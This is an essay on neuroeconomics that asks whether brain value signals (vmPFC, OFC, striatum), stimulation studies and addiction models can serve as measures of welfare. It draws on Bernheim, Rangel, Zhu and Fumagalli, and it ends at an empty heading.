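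The results from the ventral striatum are especially hard to interpret, because activity there can reflect wanting or a reward prediction error. In 17 participants, the researchers also measured how strongly these value areas responded to winning money. Those with stronger responses showed larger effects of price on vmPFC activity. They may have enjoyed the expensive-looking wine more, or been more excited by the prospect of something valuable.

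The beer experiment makes it plausible that expectations changed the taste of the wine, but the brain scans add little to the case. *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked why the researchers hadn't just asked people which wine they liked. If we doubt what people say, a scan helps only if it detects pleasure independently of their ratings. But one of the main reasons for associating the medial OFC with pleasure is that activity there follows those ratings. An increase in both may therefore mean that the price changed a judgement they both reflect, not the pleasure itself.

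### Stimulating the brain directly

Price labels affect the brain through people's beliefs. Researchers can also change brain activity directly to test whether activity that correlates with value influences choice. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that cause small electric currents in the brain tissue below.

Mickael Camus and colleagues tested whether the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where activity had risen with bids in the snack auction, contributes to valuation. In *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex decreases valuations* (2009), they applied repeated magnetic pulses to the right side of this area in people who were valuing real foods, who then valued the foods less than they did in a control condition. This suggests that the area helps produce the valuation, but not that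 the food would have tasted worse. Pulses to the front of the head can also hurt, and pain might put people off food, so a good control condition has to be equally uncomfortable.

Stimulation can change one measure of value without changing another. When researchers disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex, people more often chose an immediate reward over a larger delayed one, but their judgements of what the two rewards were worth did not change. The stimulation seems to have weakened self-control. According to the review *Invasive and Non-invasive Stimulation of the Obese Human Brain*, single sessions of stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tend to reduce food cravings but not the number of calories people eat, although repeated sessions have sometimes reduced eating too. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex influences perceived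 pleasantness*, Anderson, Cantelon and colleagues (2023) report that a weak electric current applied to the same area affected how pleasant people found food. Researchers therefore have to measure wanting, eating and enjoying food separately.

### Electrodes in the monkey OFC

The most direct evidence that OFC value signals influence choice comes from an experiment on two monkeys in Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory. As WashU Medicine reports, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed electric current into the OFC while the monkeys chose between juices. Neurons for different juices are mixed together in the OFC, so the researchers couldn't stimulate only the neurons for one juice and used range adaptation instead.

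Suppose grape juice is available in amounts worth up to 10 units of value and apple juice in amounts worth up to 20. If the neurons adapt fully to these ranges, each unit might add 4 spikes per second in the grape neurons but only 2 in the apple neurons. A current that adds 4 spikes per second to both groups has the same effect as adding one unit of value to the grape juice and two to the apple juice. The monkey should choose apple more often, although the juices haven't changed.

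In 96 sessions, a low current of 50 microamps tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. The correlation between the size of the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34, which is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also ran 33 pairs of sessions in which they kept the juices and electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer. The shift again tended to follow the range, so neither the choice of juices nor the position of the electrode could explain it.

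A stronger current, of 100 microamps or more, had a different effect. The monkeys saw one offer at a time, and stimulation during one offer made them favour the other. It also made their choices less consistent, apparently because it disrupted both the calculation of the values and the comparison between them. In the follow-up study *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. A change in choice after OFC stimulation therefore does not by itself show that the animal's values have changed.

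Padoa-Schioppa believes the same circuit is responsible for all choices based on preference, including whom to marry, but the evidence from other animals is mixed. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the medial OFC in rats, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. The same method disrupted the same rats' performance on a different task, so the inactivation was working. The team had previously switched off the lateral OFC, also without effect. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that switching off the lateral orbital area in mice severely disrupted their choices between juices.

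These differences could come from the species, the tasks or how much training the animals had. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that interfering with the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum or part of the thalamus also affects decisions. So even if the OFC contributes to a choice, a reading from it alone could miss much of what determines that choice.

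### Ultrasound in people

Focused ultrasound can reach deep areas of the human brain without surgery. Peng, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive suppression of the human nucleus accumbens (NAc) with transcranial focused ultrasound*, tried it on ten healthy adults, using fMRI to look for changes in the brain's reward network. *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* describes a later, larger experiment in which 26 adults each received ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens, ultrasound aimed at another area and a sham treatment. After each one, they learned by trial and error which options were likely to bring a reward.

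Ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens changed the BOLD response to expected reward, how quickly people learned from rewards, and how often they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded. Deep brain stimulation of the same area, which uses implanted electrodes, affected the same behaviours. These results are good evidence that the area influences what people do after a reward, but they don't show that winning felt any better.

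There is much less evidence about feelings. The review *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* describes a trial in which 19 people received either sham treatment or ultrasound to the subcallosal cingulate, a frontal area involved in mood. After 24 hours, depressive symptoms had improved by about one standard deviation more in the treated group, but after seven days there was no clear difference. A trial this small can't establish how large or reliable the benefit is.

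### Self-stimulation

In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the brains of rats at McGill University. As *On 'modified human agents'* recounts, one rat kept returning to the place where it had received a pulse of current. When the researchers let rats press a lever to deliver the current, some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive.

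These rats' choices implied that they valued the electrical current more than food, but it was almost certainly not better for them unless the pleasure made up for starving. Pressing a lever shows that an animal is driven to get something, but Berridge's experiments on wanting and liking make it unsafe to assume that the animal also enjoys it.

People can describe what they feel, but the best-known human experiments are ethically and scientifically poor. In 1963 the psychiatrist Robert Heath's group at Tulane University published a case that *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats as a clear example of mind control. The researchers implanted electrodes in eight areas of a 35-year-old man's brain and labelled them "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button that delivered the current, and kept changing which electrodes these controlled.

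Heath had begun stimulating patients' brains as a treatment for schizophrenia. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but the treatment did little for their illness, and complications such as infections and seizures were common at first. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* describes how Heath also tried to "eliminate" a patient's homosexuality by stimulating his reward system during heterosexual sex. Even patients who agreed to the surgery were in a weak position to refuse it, because they were so ill and so dependent on their doctors.

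The same dependence makes their reports of pleasure hard to trust. The experiments had few patients and few controls, and the people who chose the current also interpreted its effects. Some details also count against treating frequent pressing as a sign of pleasure. One of Heath's patients most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recover a memory, but he never quite did, and he found this frustrating.

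A later medical case shows more clearly how a strong drive can harm someone's life. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. A measure of how strongly she wanted stimulation would have been high during one of the worst periods of her life. A single case can't show how common such harm is. Nobody measured a neural value signal in her vmPFC, so the case is evidence about drive and can't show what a scan would have found.

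### Can something so easy to change be ground truth?

Whether a brain reading that changes with a price label can serve as ground truth, the standard against which researchers judge other measures, depends on what else the label changes. If a wine really is more pleasant when labeled $90, a reading that stayed the same would mislead a hedonist. If the label affects only motivation, the higher reading would mislead a hedonist but might still help a shop forecast sales. If only the signal changes, the reading is wrong for both purposes.

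Defenders of brain measures can reply that choices and self-reports are just as easy to influence. The wine experiments support this, since price labels changed people's ratings as well as their brain activity, and in *Half-Blind Tasting* they also changed choices. It would be unfair to reject neural value signals for a weakness that every available measure shares, but that doesn't justify using them as a standard for correcting choices or self-reports.

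Agreement between measures can be misleading. If the same price label raises a person's rating of a wine, her brain activity and her chance of buying it, the three measures will agree without providing three independent pieces of evidence. A wine merchant or an AI system that benefits from a higher reading could raise it by changing the label instead of the wine.

Another reply relies on the stimulation experiments. If changing OFC activity changes a monkey's choices in a predictable direction, the activity is more than a by-product of choosing. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* goes further and argues that such findings help validate the concept of value itself. The monkey results answer one version of Hayden and Niv's worry, that the activity might merely accompany choices made by some other process, but the rat results mean that this answer may not hold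 for every species or kind of choice.

But a signal can cause a choice without being evidence that the choice is good. In the monkey experiment, the current made the monkeys choose one juice more often, although it was no better than before. A researcher comparing the altered brain activity with the altered choices would find that they matched. To discover that the current had distorted both, the researcher would have to know about the electrode or have other evidence of how much the monkeys enjoyed the juice.

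## Can brain evidence separate true preferences from mistakes?

The experimenters who passed current into monkeys' brains knew which choices the current had affected. People also choose differently in different settings, but usually nobody knows which of their choices, if any, were distorted. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, describes a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he socializes with drinkers, but who at other times would gladly bind himself not to drink on those occasions. Both choices are about the same drinks in the same company, so someone trying to help him can't follow both.

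In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain why choices alone can't settle which one to follow when a person chooses differently in advance and on the spot. Some people trust the advance choice because it was made before temptation took hold. Others trust the later choice because they think people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Each side can say that its favoured choice reveals the person's true preference. Brain evidence might help if it showed that something had gone wrong in one of the two settings.

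### How a cue could cause a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argued that this does happen in addiction. Their argument relies on the brain's dopamine system, which learns to forecast rewards from cues such as a light or a smell. In the simplest model of this learning, each experience moves the forecast part of the way towards the reward:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (reward − old forecast).

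The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. If α is 0.5 and a glass of juice is always worth 10, the forecast rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and settles at 10, where the error is zero.

Addictive drugs increase dopamine directly, regardless of how pleasant they are. Suppose a drug is also worth 10, but each dose adds 4 to the prediction error. The forecast will settle at 14, because the pleasure then falls 4 short of it, which cancels out the extra 4. Bernheim cites a more extreme version, in which the drug produces a positive surprise every time, so the forecast keeps rising. When the user later encounters a cue associated with the drug, such as a bar or an old friend, this part of the brain predicts far more pleasure than the drug will give, which the user feels as a craving.

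Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, describe the resulting model without its mathematics. At any moment a person is in either a "cold" or "hot" mode. In the cold mode they choose what they prefer, which may include the drug. In the hot mode they always take the drug, whatever they prefer. They are more likely to enter the hot mode if they have used the drug heavily or live in a way that exposes them to cues.

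People in the model know this about themselves and plan for it. Suppose an evening at a bar is worth 10 to a man, an evening at home is worth 4, and a relapse would make him worse off by 20. If he has a 20% chance of relapsing at the bar and none at home, the bar is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, so he goes. If heavier use has raised the chance to 40%, the bar is worth 2, so he stays at home.

Bernheim and Rangel support the model with evidence about how addicts behave. In 2000, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Some addicts check themselves into locked clinics or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol very unpleasant. People who always choose what they want would have no reason to take options away from themselves like this.

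The model also implies that taxing a drug can make addicts worse off, even if they use too much of it. A higher price can't deter someone in the hot mode, but it does leave them with less money for everything else.

### Is a craving a mistake?

Neuroscience gives some support to the claim that drug cues create an impulse out of proportion to the pleasure that follows. Bernheim and Rangel cite studies in which dopamine-blocking drugs did not reduce the pleasure people reported from amphetamine or nicotine. Laura Ferreri's music experiment suggests that this finding may not apply to every human pleasure.

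The hot mode is a simplification. No experiment has found a switch in the brain that makes people take a drug regardless of their preferences. Bernheim and Rangel say that drug use is sometimes rational, and note that only 15–16% of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years. Their model explains why some drinks might be mistakes, but it doesn't provide a test for whether a particular drink was one.

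A craving might also change what is good for a person, just as hunger makes a sandwich worth more to them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that hunger is relevant to welfare. If a craving makes a drink more satisfying, or going without it more painful, the man in the bar may be right to drink.

Bernheim replies that the man presumably takes such feelings into account when he commits not to drink. He has been in that bar before, knows how bad the craving gets, and still wants to bind himself. This is a good answer for an experienced addict, but less convincing for someone who committed on a calm morning and had forgotten what a craving feels like.

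### A welfare rule based on choices

The addiction model assumes that people have preferences that their actions don't always follow. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) develops a rule that doesn't need this assumption. Under this rule, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. If she chooses A in some settings and B in others, the rule doesn't rank them.

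To apply the rule, an economist has to separate the options from the settings. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else chooses for the person. A red car is still red if someone else picks it for her, so its colour is part of the option. When she chooses, or an arbitrary number she saw just beforehand, belongs to the act of choosing, so they treat it as part of the setting.

The rule can never rank options in a circle. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. When someone offers him all three, he has to pick one, say tea. He has now chosen tea when water was available, so the rule no longer ranks water as better for him than tea. The same thing happens whichever drink he picks.

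Suppose a woman is choosing between two phone contracts, A and B. B costs less each month but has a $300 fee for leaving early. She chooses A when a salesman describes everything aloud, but B when he describes the monthly prices aloud and gives her the fee only in writing.

| Choices kept as evidence | What she chose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A once, B once | None |
| Only the one with the spoken fee | A | A is better for her |
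| Only the one with the written fee | B | B is better for her |

Whoever decides which choices to exclude also decides the verdict. How many times she chose each option makes no difference. If she had chosen B in nine shops that put the fee in writing and A in one that read it aloud, the rule would still give no verdict. A would count as better if we excluded the nine choices, and B if we excluded the one.

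Bernheim and Rangel therefore want economists to keep every choice as evidence unless they have an objective reason to exclude it. If an economist excludes the choice of B because she thinks A is the sensible contract, she is replacing the customer's preference with her own.

### What a brain scan could add

Bernheim finds an objective reason to discount some choices in the principle that only informed choices deserve respect. He gives a similar example, in which someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing. We would discount the choice that depended on reading if we learned that the room was dark, that an eye doctor had certified the person as blind, or that a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision.

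In the phone shop, such a scan would be evidence about whether the customer knew about the fee, just as the lights being off would be. Nobody would need to measure how much she valued either contract. This avoids the main problem with the decoders trained on choices, which learn to reproduce a shopper's false beliefs along with her tastes.

Bernheim's argument extends a principle that economists already accept. If the shop never gave the woman the written sheet, her choice of B wouldn't show that she was willing to risk the fee. Bernheim argues that the same should be true if she received the sheet but didn't read it, or read it and forgot, because she still chose without taking the fee into account.

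He applies the same reasoning to false information. A customer who misreads a $300 fee as $30 is in the same position as one whose salesman told her the fee was $30. If we know she believed the fee was $30, her choice still shows that she prefers B with a $30 fee to A. If we don't know what she believed, we have to exclude her choice.

Research on attention, memory, forecasting and learning could help identify when people fail to take in what they see or hear. Bernheim treats addiction as one such case. In his view, a man who drinks in response to a cue is relying on a bad forecast, so the economist should exclude that choice and follow the man's commitment not to drink.

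But a lack of attention doesn't prove that a choice was mistaken. Someone who is sure she will keep her phone contract for years has little reason to read about the fee for leaving early. Even if a scan proved that she never looked at the fee, she might still have chosen B had she known about it. Bernheim's argument favours A only if she chose A whenever she knew about the fee. Economists would still need to observe an informed choice, or have good reason to predict one.

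The shop could also find out what she knew by asking her what the fee is, which may be cheaper than a scan. Brain evidence would be more useful where people can't report the error, as when they experience a distorted forecast only as a strong urge. In his 2009 chapter, Bernheim called the use of neuroeconomics for judging welfare "largely unexplored".

### Why Bernheim wouldn't let a scan overrule a choice

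Bernheim is much less hopeful about measuring welfare directly from brain activity. Researchers would have to find all the activity that reflects well-being and filter out unrelated signals from the same regions. They would then have to combine readings from different regions and times. For example, one option might make someone feel better today, while another might make her feel better tomorrow. If today's feelings already include looking forward to tomorrow, adding the two days' readings could count part of tomorrow's well-being twice.

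Identifying brain activity that reflects pleasure is circular in the same way as training a decoder on choices. Researchers treat activity as a sign of pleasure only if people choose the things that produce it or report pleasure when it occurs. Activity identified from reports therefore can't show which reports are wrong, and using activity identified from choices to correct reports assumes that choices are the better guide to pleasure.

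Bernheim expresses the problem in two equations. Let E be a person's circumstances, s her neural signals, u her well-being and h the happiness she reports. Then

u = V(s, E) and h = R(u, s, E).

V describes how her well-being depends on her brain activity and circumstances. R describes how she turns her well-being into a questionnaire answer, which may also depend on a passing sensation or on what she is used to. Researchers can observe s and h in many circumstances, but they can't observe u, V or R.

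Suppose a woman rates her happiness as 6 out of 7 both before and after a pay rise, while a neural signal increases from 50 to 60. She may be happier but now have a stricter standard for answering 6. Or she may be no happier, and the signal may have increased because her situation is new. Both explanations fit the data. Researchers could rule out the first by assuming that her answers depend only on her well-being and always rise with it. But then they could rank her circumstances from her answers alone, without the scan.

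For these reasons, Bernheim would not use a brain measure to overrule a consistent choice. If someone always picked A over B, however the choice was presented, and the brain measure ranked B higher, he would assume that the measure did not capture something that mattered to that person.

But people can also be consistently wrong. The woman who believes her sugary cereal is healthy may choose it in every shop. Bernheim's principle of informed choice lets an economist exclude these purchases once he knows about her false belief. If she has never chosen a cereal with the right information, though, he has no choices left from which to infer what she would have preferred.

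### Zhu's framework

*When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* (Zhu, 2025) sets out the steps between a brain signal and a claim about welfare. This theoretical preprint, by an undergraduate at University College London, contains no new experiments. Many of its points come from Bernheim and other economists, but it shows clearly where each assumption enters the argument.

Zhu separates the neural signal, the computational model of how the person decides, and the welfare criterion, which defines what is better or worse for them. Suppose vmPFC activity rises when a recovering alcoholic sees a drink. The signal might show that the drink has become more valuable in his decision, and a model might explain how this led him to drink. But neither can show that drinking was bad for him without a welfare criterion, such as his long-run interests or how he feels from moment to moment.

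Zhu proposes four conditions for using neural data in judgements about welfare:

1. The signal has to be a valid measure of a specific quantity in the model, such as value or reward prediction error. This has to hold across relevant tasks and people, or researchers have to understand why it varies.
2. The data have to rule out other models that would lead to different conclusions about welfare. If they can't, the researchers have to say so.
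3. Anyone who draws a conclusion about welfare has to state their criterion and defend it.
4. Anyone who proposes a policy has to explain how it would use the neural evidence in practice, including how it would deal with privacy, fairness and uncertainty.

Context normalization already makes the first condition hard to meet, but even a perfect signal could fail the second. Zhu illustrates how addiction might work with a model in which

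value used in the decision = λ × long-run value + (1 − λ) × short-run value.

Here λ (lambda) is the weight the person gives to the long run. Suppose not drinking is worth 0, while a drink has a long-run value of −4 and a short-run value of 6. When λ is 0.8, the drink is worth 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2, so the man refuses it. If a cue lowers λ to 0.5, the drink is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = 1, so he accepts.

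Zhu points out that a different model might explain the same behaviour. The cue might change the man's internal state so that the drink really becomes better for him, raising its value from −2 to 1. Both models predict that he will refuse the drink without the cue and accept it with the cue. If the neural signal follows the value used in the decision, they also predict the same brain activity. But the drink leaves him worse off by 4 in the first model, if long-run value is the welfare criterion there, and better off by 1 in the second.

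More scans of the same kind wouldn't help, because under both models the signal should correspond to −2 without the cue and 1 with it. Researchers would need evidence that the two models predict differently. They might measure how much he enjoys the drink, or whether the cue weakens activity in prefrontal areas involved in self-control. Zhu notes that many studies report reduced prefrontal control in addicted people.

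Even if this evidence favoured the first model, it couldn't show that only the long run matters. Someone could agree that the cue lowered λ and still think an evening's pleasure matters too. As Zhu says, brain data can't determine whether everyone with an addiction would be better off abstaining than managing their use.

Zhu's example also differs from Bernheim and Rangel's theory, in which the mistake is a false forecast, such as expecting 14 units of pleasure from a drug that gives 10. In their theory, the brain's forecasting system and its slower reasoning serve the same preferences and are not separate selves. Zhu's formula doesn't require a false forecast. The man may know exactly how the drink will feel and what it will do to him, and still give more weight to tonight. That is much harder to call a mistake without taking sides between the two kinds of value.

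### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification". They object that it treats each of us as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes any inconsistency.

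Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit comes first. He knows how both taste and what they do to his health. Correcting his reasoning may not reveal which he really prefers, because he may not have made an error. A brain scan might show a stronger response to cake on Monday and to fruit on Tuesday, but this would only repeat the inconsistency in his choices.

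The objection applies most clearly to an early version of Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002) says that cues change how the brain represents a decision but leave the underlying preferences unchanged. That description cannot apply to an addict who has no settled preference about drinking.

Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could judge a person's preferences by structural rationality without claiming that a consistent set already exists in her head. But the man in the cafeteria could become consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit, so consistency alone doesn't determine which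 is better for him.

The best reply is to stop looking for hidden preferences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper by Bernheim, defends the rule he developed with Rangel because it relies directly on choices and makes no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them. In the cafeteria, the rule doesn't determine which option is better, and the economist doesn't have to invent an answer. In the phone shop, the economist can exclude a choice because the customer didn't know about an actual fee.

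This reply largely answers the objection, though it limits what brain evidence can do. A scan could help show that someone chose without an important piece of information, but not which of two informed choices reflects what they truly want. Hedonists and others who don't think welfare should depend on choices would also reject the rule.

Addiction is harder to classify than the phone contract. The fee is in the contract, so anyone can check what the customer missed. To show that an addict is wrong about how much pleasure the drug will give him, researchers have to compare his forecast with the pleasure he gets, which they measure mostly by asking him.

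## Would an accurate reading of value be a measure of welfare?

A scanner that measured exactly how strongly a person values each option in front of her, without noise or drift, would solve most of the practical problems with today's neural value signals. But anyone who used it to judge how well her life was going would still have to show that its readings measured her welfare, or were at least good evidence of it.

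The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts neuroscience can show that an accurate reading of value would measure welfare. His doctoral thesis, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics* (2011), distinguishes decision utility and experienced utility from "neural utility", the activity of brain areas that respond to how desirable something is. *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013) argues against basing the economic theory of choice on any neural or psychological notion of utility. *(F)utility Exposed* (2022) argues that attempts to build accurate neural and psychological measures of utility face severe conceptual and evidential problems, and that even if someone solved those problems, the measures could not directly inform judgements about welfare or policy.

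### Why Fumagalli doubts the measures

The thesis argues for the first claim in detail. One argument is that a signal identified from people's choices or reports may be unable to correct those choices or reports. Fumagalli considers the reply that researchers could work out how brain activity relates to feeling in one group and then apply the result to other people. He answers that the relation would still come from choices and reports, which limits what the scans can add.

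Calibration is more useful than this answer implies. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people first trusted thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold, but later trusted the readings over that sense. Cool water feels warm to a hand that has just been in snow, and we now go by the thermometer. People came to trust thermometers this much partly because melting ice gave nearly the same reading every time and because different instruments agreed. So calibration isn't hopelessly circular, but neural value signals lack a fixed point like melting ice. Nobody has found an experience that produces the same reading in every context, and range adaptation is a reason to expect that nobody will.

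Fumagalli next argues that the same recordings fit more than one account of how the brain arrives at a value. Researchers disagree about how many stages the process has and which areas take part. Different kinds of reward tend to activate different circuits, and most of the areas involved also do other jobs, so a rise in activity may have nothing to do with value. More precise recordings might rule out some accounts, but they wouldn't by themselves show which activity is the value.

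Fumagalli also points out that pleasure is something a person feels, whereas a scan records something other people can observe. Even if every change in feeling goes with a change in the brain, we might not be able to learn what the feeling is like from a complete record of the brain. He treats this as an open question in philosophy. He adds, following the philosopher David Papineau, that a word like "pain" is vague enough for several brain states to fit it equally well. These points matter less for everyday measurement than for the philosophy of mind, since a doctor can find out that aspirin relieved a patient's headache without knowing what the headache was like.

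The last group of problems concerns adding up pleasure over time. Kahneman's method assumes that the order of moments doesn't affect the total, that every moment counts equally, and that any two moments are comparable. Fumagalli objects to the first assumption because a nap feels different after a day in bed than after a day of hard calculation. Kahneman and his colleagues reply that each moment's reading should already include the effects of what came before, so the nap after hard calculation gets a higher number. Fumagalli doubts that existing measures capture all these effects, but a perfect scanner would capture them.

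A perfect scanner wouldn't justify the other two assumptions. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person may have only weak psychological connections to herself in the distant future, which might give her a reason to care less about that later self's pleasures. And many people could not say whether they would rather suffer terrible physical pain or deep depression. A scanner might read −70 for the pain and −72 for the depression, but its designer must already have assumed that both belong on the same scale.

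### What a perfect measure would leave open

Fumagalli's argument for the second claim grants that the measures are accurate. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. How well a life goes may depend on things besides feelings and brain activity, such as freedom, autonomy and achievement.
2. Some of the things that produce very high readings, such as addictive drugs, can ruin a person's life.
3. Someone therefore has to judge, separately from the measurement, that the measured quantity is what makes a life go well.
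4. Even people who agree that pleasure is what matters have to decide whether to count pleasure as people feel it, expect it or remember it, and over what period.
5. Brain data can't make these judgements, and can't show who should make them when people disagree.

If this is right, a government can't determine from brain scans alone which policy would make people better off. The same is true of income, life expectancy and satisfaction surveys. Such measures can still be useful, just as doctors find blood pressure readings useful even though the readings don't show that a long life is worth having.

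The abstract of a conference talk, *(F)utility Exposed* (Fumagalli 2018), said that neural measures could not "inform" welfare analyses at all, while the abstract of the published article says they could not "directly inform" them. The thesis had already accepted that brain research might produce indicators that complement the ones economists use. Adding "directly" makes the claim weaker and much easier to defend. The weaker claim allows someone who already has a theory of welfare to use brain readings as evidence, and how good that evidence is depends on the theory.

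Two imaginary people show how much the theory matters. The first is an engineer who gives up a comfortable job to campaign against a factory that is poisoning a river. She sleeps badly, receives threats and misses her friends, but says she would do it again. The second is a woman who grew up very poor and left school at ten. Everyone around her taught her to expect little. She doesn't want to go back to school, and she is delighted when she has enough to eat for the day. In the 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Jon Elster made cases like hers well known as examples of people adapting their desires to what they can get.

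### Felt pleasure

If hedonism is true, an accurate record of a person's pleasure and pain, on a cardinal scale with a true zero, would be a measure of her welfare. Hedonists deny the first step of Fumagalli's argument, and they can answer the fourth by counting every pleasure when the person feels it, including the pleasures of looking forward and remembering. They can also reject his second claim, but his first is a more serious problem for them.

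Hedonists need a measure of how pleasant people's experiences are, but the imaginary scanner measures how strongly people value their options. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine points out that the brain's processing of reward may be related to pleasure in complex ways but doesn't have to be conscious. The engineer's value signal might be strongest for carrying on with the campaign, even though most of her days are unpleasant. A hedonist would conclude that she has made her life worse, perhaps for an excellent reason, and the reading wouldn't show this.

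Suppose the scanner did record felt pleasure. The woman who has adapted to poverty might have readings as high as those of someone much richer. If so, hedonism implies that she is just as well off, at least while the readings last. Many philosophers take this as an objection to hedonism. Hedonists can reply that poverty usually brings hunger, illness and worry, which a continuous record would pick up even if she had stopped complaining about them. That would be an advantage over asking her how satisfied she is with her life. But the reply wouldn't answer the objection for someone who had adapted completely.

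A perfect record of pleasure could also be the same for a real life and a convincing illusion. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things rather than just feel as if we were doing them. Bernheim makes a similar point about preferring freedom and a grasp on reality to pleasant illusions. The intuition may partly reflect a reluctance to change. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, close to half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. This weakens the argument against hedonism, but many still chose to leave without knowing whether real life would be better.

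### Preferences as evidence

According to a simple preference theory, the engineer is better off for having joined the campaign, because that is what she most wanted. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects such theories, even those that count only informed and rational preferences. He still thinks preferences can be evidence of welfare. Hersch explains in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that Hausman treats a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser if she has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and is trying to benefit herself.

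Hersch describes a person who drinks water that she knows contains a fatal dose of arsenic, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. She knows the facts and understands that dying is bad for her, but she isn't trying to benefit herself. A perfect scanner would correctly show a strong preference for drinking the water, even though drinking it would kill her.

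The engineer's case is less extreme but has the same structure. Suppose the campaign's discomfort is worth −6 to her and its benefit to the people downstream is worth 14. A signal for the option's total value would be 8. If only her own comfort counts towards her welfare, the right number is −6. If succeeding at something she cares about also makes her own life go better, the right number is higher, but the signal can't show how much higher. *The Philosophers' Magazine* essay reports that the vmPFC combines the reward from an object with the reward from agreeing with other people about it. To find out how much of a value concerns the person's own good, a researcher would need to measure the parts before the brain combines them, if it represents them separately at all.

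The woman who has adapted to poverty is trying to benefit herself when she stays away from school, but she may not meet Hausman's other two conditions. She may not know what schooling could offer her, and a lifetime of low expectations may have made her a poor judge of it. A perfect scanner would correctly show that she hardly wants to go.

On an informed preference theory, her welfare depends on what she would want if she knew more, and no scan of her present brain can show that. Researchers could offer her a year of lessons and then ask her again. But the lessons would change her as well as inform her, so if she then wanted to continue, we couldn't be sure whether it was because she was better informed or because her tastes had changed. Fumagalli (2025) defends this family of theories against its critics in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. Anyone he convinces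 will have the standard of welfare that his earlier argument required, but will still need a way to find out what people's informed preferences are.

Hausman thinks economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare without first settling on a theory of welfare. They can check his three conditions against beliefs that nearly everyone accepts, for example that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that the same beliefs also support using other evidence, such as satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When that evidence and people's choices favor different policies, Hausman's account gives no reason to side with the choices. Sarch (2015) similarly argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available.

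Hersch's objection applies to brain readings too. If evidence of welfare is enough, a neural value signal could be useful even if no one has proved that it measures welfare itself. But a government might find that scans support building a new park while surveys support a new library. Hausman's account provides no way to decide which to believe, and more precise scans wouldn't help, because the dispute would be about how relevant the scans were.

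### One item on a list

The scanner is least useful under objective list theories. Many lists include enjoyment, so a reading of felt pleasure could measure that item, but a reading of how strongly someone wants things might not measure even that. For the engineer, the list would also include what the campaign achieved, her courage, and the friendships she has neglected. For the woman in poverty, it would include her lack of schooling, her health, and how little control she has over her life. Asking her to read a newspaper would be a better test of whether she can read than scanning her brain.

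The signal might still serve as a rough proxy for welfare if people with more of the things on the list tended to have stronger readings. Adaptation undermines this proxy, because a person who has come to terms with having little may respond strongly to small improvements while she still lacks many of those things. The proxy would then be least reliable for the people governments most need to notice.

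### People who can't choose or speak

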